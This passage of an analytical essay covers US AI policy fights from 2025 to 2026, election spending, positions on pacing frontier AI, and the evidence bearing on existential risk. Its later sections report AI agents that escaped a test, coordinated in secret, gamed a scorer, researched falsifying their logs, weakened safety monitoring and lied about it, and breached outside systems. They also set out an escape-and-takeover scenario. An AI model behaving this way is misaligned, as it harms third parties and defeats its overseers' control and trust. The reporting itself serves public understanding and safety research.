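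### Washington pushes back

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told his officials to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a blueprint for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny. The plan also recommended research into how models work and federal tests for threats to national security, so it was not wholly accelerationist.

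The administration's allies then tried to block state laws through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies have a reasonable case for preemption, because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive. A strong national standard could protect people better than most states do, but banning state laws without replacing them would amount to deregulation.

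In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt failed that December, and NOTUS attributes both defeats to opposition from both parties. Bannon campaigned against the first ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise on that ban because she thought the compromise would leave children and musicians unprotected. Concerns unrelated to extinction therefore did much to preserve the states' power to pass laws about catastrophic risks.

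On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticises news outlets that reported he had blocked such laws, since a president cannot cancel a state law by order. He could make the laws costly to defend, but states kept passing them.

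The White House published its own framework for a national law in March 2026. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. The bill would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

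That same month Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Yet his administration also shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Garekar reports that officials feared people could get around the two models' cybersecurity safeguards. With no AI safety law to apply, the officials used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The ban lasted a couple of weeks. Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the government lifted it after Anthropic added safeguards.

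An administration opposed to AI regulation had therefore imposed a harsher restriction than anything in SB 53. Its concern was hacking, not extinction, and no law had set out in advance what standard companies had to meet. Accelerationists can fairly cite the episode as an example of arbitrary power, but it is also a reason to put the standard in writing.

Congress still passed no comprehensive AI legislation. In September 2026, as Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

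### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the industry spent heavily on those elections through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they act independently of the candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards and opposes a freeze on state laws unless adequate federal laws replace them. Each network has one committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

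| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Given by those funders | $125 million | $40 million |
| Passed to its campaign committees | $20 million to each party's committee | $15.4 million to the Democratic one, $7.9 million to the Republican one, $1 million to a joint one |

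These totals come from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, which took most of them from Federal Election Commission filings shortly before the vote. Leading the Future raised money early, reporting $50.3 million raised and $11 million spent between August and December 2025 (Leading the Future, 2026). Public First's finances are harder to follow because the nonprofit at its centre does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on condition that it not be spent on elections. Outsiders cannot easily check whether that condition was met, because the nonprofit also funds the super PACs.

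The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but his loss was hardly a victory for deregulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them.

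After that primary, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the group spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats, by Stan's account, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Democrats did well across the country, so these results can't be used to determine how many votes AI moved.

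Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that they often never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also adjusted their messages about Trump to suit the audience. Even that network, which a safety-minded company funds, evidently did not think warnings about superintelligence would win every seat. Safety and transparency groups had mostly been describing AI as a threat to jobs, children and the environment, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

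### What voters object to

On the same day in November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which restricted construction in various ways. The news site Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes were presumably held where people were already upset, so the results may not reflect national opinion. They do show that opposition to data centres can win elections, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits that anger with helping Democrats in several important races.

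National polls find broad unease about AI but leave its causes unclear. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Someone worried about losing a job would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Quinnipiac asked more directly in September, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

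That second figure is too high to dismiss the existential argument as the concern of a few people in California. But it combines mild worry with serious alarm, and respondents could say they were worried without giving anything up. They were not asked whether they would forgo better medicine or cheaper services to reduce the risk, or whether it would change their vote.

Most of the restrictive side's votes probably come from concerns other than existential threat. People have voted directly against data centres, and senators defended state laws partly to protect children and musicians. No comparable vote has depended on concern about superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks interpreted the midterms as showing that the public was ready for a pause in frontier training, but the ballot measures are weak evidence for that, since a voter can oppose a nearby data centre and have no objection to a company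 training the same model in another state.

The existential argument has contributed more to the content of the laws. People worried about catastrophe helped write SB 1047, and its successors in California and New York kept the focus on the largest models. The same worry brought in much of Anthropic's money. Without that worry, American states would probably still have rules on chatbots and hiring, but fewer on how companies develop frontier models.

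This alliance may not last. If a company paid for its own power, lowered its neighbours' electricity bills and kept children off its chatbots, many of its current opponents would have little left to complain about, but the people who fear extinction would still want it to stop.

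## Positions between the two camps

Someone can fear AI without wanting to stop it, or doubt that superintelligence is coming and still want governments to prepare for disasters. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would speed up the technologies that protect people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. Dario Amodei, whose company is one of the leading AI developers, wants all of them to slow down.

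### Defensive acceleration

Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (Fortune, 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he thought AI was fundamentally different from earlier inventions and deserved unusual care. He also doubted that pursuing profit would lead to the inventions people most need, so he cared about the direction of progress as well as its speed.

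Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The d stands for "defensive", or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential", according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. He argued that people can stay safe without a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in the Swiss mountains, but that on the open steppe, where attack is easy, they need a strong protector, who may then oppress them. He wanted inventions that would make the whole world more like Switzerland. He complained that accelerationists and their opponents both had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

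He favoured air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, sewage tests for new infections, and vaccines that laboratories can develop quickly to defend against engineered diseases. Satellite internet and local power supplies would keep a country running after an attack on its main networks. He also wanted better encryption and software that programmers can prove free of certain faults. He praised Community Notes, a system on Twitter that adds a correction to a post only when users who normally disagree find the correction helpful.

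*d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit whose themes also included longevity and neurotechnology. Buterin hopes that linking brains to computers will help people keep up with AI, so neurotechnology is arguably defensive. Longer lives may be desirable, but they don't protect anyone from an attack. A d/acc label broad enough to include longevity could end up covering whatever its supporters like.

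Defensive technology is often hard to tell from offensive technology. Air filters are purely defensive, but vaccine researchers may need to study how a virus could become more dangerous, and a country with a good missile shield can attack others with less fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972 partly for that reason.

An AI tool that finds security holes in software can favour attackers or defenders, depending on how good it is. Suppose a program has 100 holes, both sides have the same chance of finding each one, and the defenders repair every hole they find. If the AI finds each hole 10% of the time, attackers can expect to find 9 that the defenders missed. At 50% they can expect to find 25. At 90% the number falls to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. Improving the tool therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern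 that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. The example assumes that the two sides search independently and that defenders make repairs before anyone attacks, which many hospitals and small companies would fail to do.

By January 2025, Buterin still supported speeding up defence but doubted that it would be enough. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) accepted that AGI might be only a few years away and that people would also have to slow dangerous technologies down. He would begin by making those who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shut the hardware down unless three international bodies all signed a permission every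 week. The same permission would cover every machine worldwide, so nobody could switch off a rival's computers and keep their own running.

This brings Buterin close to MIRI's proposal for an off switch. It also needs the kind of central authority he distrusts, though his design limits that authority to one action. He had good reason to add it, since filters and encryption would do little to stop a superintelligence that already ran the factories and computers those defences depended on.

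### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, deny that AI is exceptional in the way Buterin believes. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI like "a separate species" that might become superintelligent and act on its own. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, considers the fundamental question in the dispute to be whether AI is normal.

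Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a model can do from what people do with it. After researchers improve a model, a company must turn it into a product, customers must learn to use it, and organisations must rearrange their work around it. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings to suit the motors. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals bought a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in one hospital system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI to transform society "over decades".

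"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, recommends resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. A resilient society can absorb a shock and recover from it, even one that nobody predicted. For example, a company cannot train a model to refuse every request for a fraudulent email, because the same words might be honest marketing. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would also protect whistleblowers, collect reports of accidents and fund better defences. They oppose drastic restrictions because these would concentrate AI in a few hands, and would do great harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

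*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that "normal" does not mean AI's effects will be mild or easy to foresee, as some readers had thought. It says policymakers will have to react quickly because they cannot foresee what AI will do. *AI is not normal technology* objects that the original essay still understates AI's impact, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention has.

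The advances of 2026 do limited damage to the argument, because slow effects on the economy are compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. An AI can prove a famous theorem without changing how a hospital admits patients. The argument is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without persuading a customer or redesigning a factory. If AI speeds up that research, models could become far more capable before the rest of society has adapted to the previous ones. The argument is also weaker for criminals, who don't wait for safety approval before using a new model.

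In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to readers who accepted their economics but not their views on safety. They answer the point about criminals by explaining that slow adoption supports only their forecast about jobs, while their case on misuse rests on resilience. They call *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep dangerous AI away from most people, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Once somebody leaks or copies the model, there is nothing else to stop an attack. But they also warn that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience may have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

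Narayanan and Kapoor's moderate position depends on governments doing a lot of work soon, and on the type of AI. In a November 2025 article written with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So they disagree with people who fear superintelligence mainly about whether and when anyone will build it.

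### Amodei's change of mind

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei rejected "doomerism", by which he meant seeing disaster as inevitable and thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. He also wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, but eight months later he asked the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over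 the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
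3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's, on terms that each side can verify.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Under a pause, companies would stop and later resume, while under pacing somebody would set their speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares this to "flattening the curve" in a pandemic. He also objects that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. As a result, opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear.

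Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from today's models how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

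He is probably right that alignment research is more productive now. But governments could have used the time in 2023 to write the rules and negotiate the agreements he now wants, neither of which required a capable model. His reasoning is also risky as a general policy. If researchers learn the most from models that are nearly dangerous, companies will keep postponing a slowdown until little time is left to use it.

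### The dispute of September 2026

The essay appeared on 12 September. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, adds Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and says they all agreed within hours. Jensen Huang dissented. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Parekh reports that Washington called the idea a hoax.

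Most of these people had money at stake. A slower race could mean fewer orders for Huang's chips. Altman and Musk might welcome a limit on speed because, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning. A leader can also gain from a limit, since it may stop others from catching up. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and points out that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) likewise allows that support for pacing may be sincere, but argues that the extra time would help the leading companies strategically.

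In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge is plausible in one respect, because Amodei wants governments to require his rivals to adopt a practice that Anthropic already follows. But the rules he has since proposed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not cover the start-ups that Andreessen worries about. They would most burden a few well-funded challengers, including developers of the strongest open-weight models.

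An agreement among competitors to slow AI development may also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and good intentions are not usually a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was unsafe. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because each leader might have spoken independently.

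The suit nevertheless shows why Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts that November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### The White House accord

Trump's answer was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

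1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with problems.

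The accord created no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. He compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September cited in the same article, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

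*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so both men could be satisfied, and Huang could sign without accepting pacing. The fourth layer relies on directors willing to confront management, and OpenAI's directors lost their confrontation with Altman in 2023.

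### Five principles and a delayed model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into proposals for a law. He again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

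Under Amodei's five principles, a leading company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal use. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and recursive self-improvement would be subject to a speed limit. Finally, regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants this law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could go further in most areas. Complying with it would not protect companies from lawsuits.

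Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. This fixed wait would slow development proportionally more as self-improvement sped up. If a company needs four months to build each model with the help of the last, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months, less than double. If AI later cut the work to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to about four months, four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

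Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

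These steps involve some sacrifice, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic is giving up. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Basu notes that the company's leaked prospectus had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies are supposed to warn investors about serious risks, so this warning is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

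### The wrong people, or too little

Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks Amodei's ideas sound appealing but objects to letting an industry design its own supervision. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they depend on those backers. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

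This was a strong objection to September's voluntary scheme. The November proposals answer part of it, since a law would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. They leave the question of pay open, and Karpf's deeper complaint is that a company should not be choosing the rules.

A few people support pacing because they want AI to advance quickly. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a soldiers' saying that careful movements save time. An accelerationist who fears a public backlash has reason to agree, because a serious accident might bring a long ban. Suppose a company gives up six weeks a year for five years, 30 weeks in total, and an accident would bring a two-year ban. The company gains time overall only if its caution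 lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 29 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks a year. The argument is stronger if the ban would last for decades, or if the accident itself would do great harm.

Others think Amodei has asked for far too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with him about state laws and lawsuits. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects the strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads the field and rivals copy its good practices. Rivals also copy its speed, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate.

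For the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the research itself. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would shift most computing power from improving models to serving customers and safety work.

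| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capability research | 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months, to the same two points (Lifland) |
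| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

All these figures come from models of a process that nobody has yet fully observed, and Lifland describes his estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The comparison between measures is more useful than any single figure, and it suggests that rules on how companies use AI in their own research would matter much more than when one company begins a training run.

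Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead is far too short for the country to do this alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing. His plan is close to what Hendrycks and MIRI want. Amodei, by contrast, believes developers can learn to make AI safe while they continue to build it. Larsen and Dean's plan might gain a year. They expect that even this would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put a more lasting agreement in place.

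## Whether the evidence supports the existential argument

If the existential argument is right, AI systems should sometimes acquire aims their developers never intended, and should try to gain access or avoid supervision when that serves those aims. These problems should get harder to control as the systems improve, and AI should speed up its own development. Sceptics such as Andreessen and LeCun expect AI to fail the way other machines do. They expect engineers to find and repair the faults, and progress to be gradual enough for safeguards to keep up.

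Both views allow for a good deal of misbehaviour, so an incident doesn't by itself favour either. The more useful evidence is whether the system recognised that it was exceeding its instructions, whether it tried to hide this, and what stopped it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

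OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking problems and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the problems contained mistakes that made them impossible to solve as intended, and agents that received these problems began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

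The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. But Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; they were trying to fool the scorer. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent proposed a malicious change to a piece of software with a misleading description.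 Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and stayed out.

The attack is good evidence for two premises of the existential argument. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but its agents pursued a passing score by means OpenAI would have forbidden. The agents also adopted an aim nobody had given them, getting into Hugging Face, because it seemed useful, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting ambitions, since nothing METR reported suggests that the agents sought power for any purpose beyond the test.

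METR's investigation was too narrow to rule that out. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could cover and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents, including a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They could not experiment on the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, but METR studied neither.

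### Other incidents, and how a sceptic would read them

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers reported another incident, which is not among the four.

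OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to Fortune. In one of them, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not find out until September. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

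These are only the cases that companies chose to describe in detail. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants outsiders to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones. In a June overview, METR (2026) charted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user wanted. The distinction is useful because reckless and deceptive agents call for different remedies. A company can give a reckless agent fewer permissions, but a deceptive one may also corrupt the information the company uses to decide which permissions are safe.

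A sceptic can accept all of these facts and still find them reassuring. The worst incidents happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack, using faulty problems or a connection that should not have existed. These are ordinary engineering mistakes that engineers can correct. The damage was small, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the health portal breach minor, though he also called the breach completely unacceptable. The companies then published what had gone wrong, which helped everyone else avoid it. LeCun compares AI to the jet engine, which became safe through decades of small improvements without any general theory of safety. On that comparison, the 2026 incidents are like the engine failures that helped engineers make jets safer.

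This reading explains the causes of the incidents well but is less convincing about their size. The damage was small partly because the agents' aims were modest, and a system that went to the same lengths for a more dangerous aim could do far more harm. Detection was also slow. OpenAI's agents had been using hidden message boards for about two months before the attack, and the list of known incidents leaves out any that went undetected.

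### Where Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) studies the disagreement about extinction by using language models to break podcast interviews into premises and conclusions, then looking for the earliest points where two speakers conflict. A version revised in September 2026 traces the conflict between Andreessen and Yudkowsky to one factual claim and one causal claim.

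Andreessen asserted that the existential argument makes no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events that someone could look for. Andreessen also said the feared machine was incoherent, because it would have to be clever enough to destroy the world yet limited enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, by describing how such a machine would escape. Their disagreements over how likely disaster is and what counts as science followed from these two disputes.

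In Yudkowsky's sequence, an AI system finds security flaws, uses them to reach the internet without asking anyone, hides its escape, improves itself in secret and eventually becomes able to kill everyone. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took some of the early steps. None of the published cases describes a system that improved itself in secret, and few show a sustained effort to hide from people. The early stages of Yudkowsky's account can therefore be tested, and some have been observed, but the later stages remain a prediction.

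The attack on Hugging Face also weakens Andreessen's charge of contradiction, because the agents behind it combined great technical skill with a foolish aim. Hundreds of them did difficult, well-organised research to get past a check that apparently did not exist.

Truong and colleagues found that people who disagree about the risk of extinction seldom differ over values, since hardly anyone on either side thinks extinction would be acceptable. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is a useful guide when a single failure could be final. The method has limits, because language models did most of the sorting and podcast guests do not always give their real reasons. But if the finding is roughly right, the disagreement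 is about how the world works, so evidence could in principle reduce it.

### Why the risk has been low so far

AI companies have begun publishing estimates of the danger from their own models. In an early example, described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". In February 2026 it also argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which does not mean that the risk was high. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence might still support the lower rating.

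METR reviewed the August estimate on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a weakness that the company did disclose, an occasion when unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

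Each camp can quote this review. Accelerationists can point out that an independent group with access to private material agreed that the risk was low. Advocates of restriction can point to the reason it was low, which seems more important. Training that makes one model safe may also work on a better one, but when a model is safe because it is weak, every improvement removes some of the protection.

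Models are losing that weakness quickly, at least in hacking. In April 2026 an Anthropic model became the first to break through a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, a set-up error had given the models extra access, and nobody was defending the network, so this does not show that the models could take over a real company with an alert security team, and taking over the world would require much more. But the two results came only eight months apart, which is a short time to design and test new safeguards, and LeCun's prediction that safeguards will keep up depends on having enough time.

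### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

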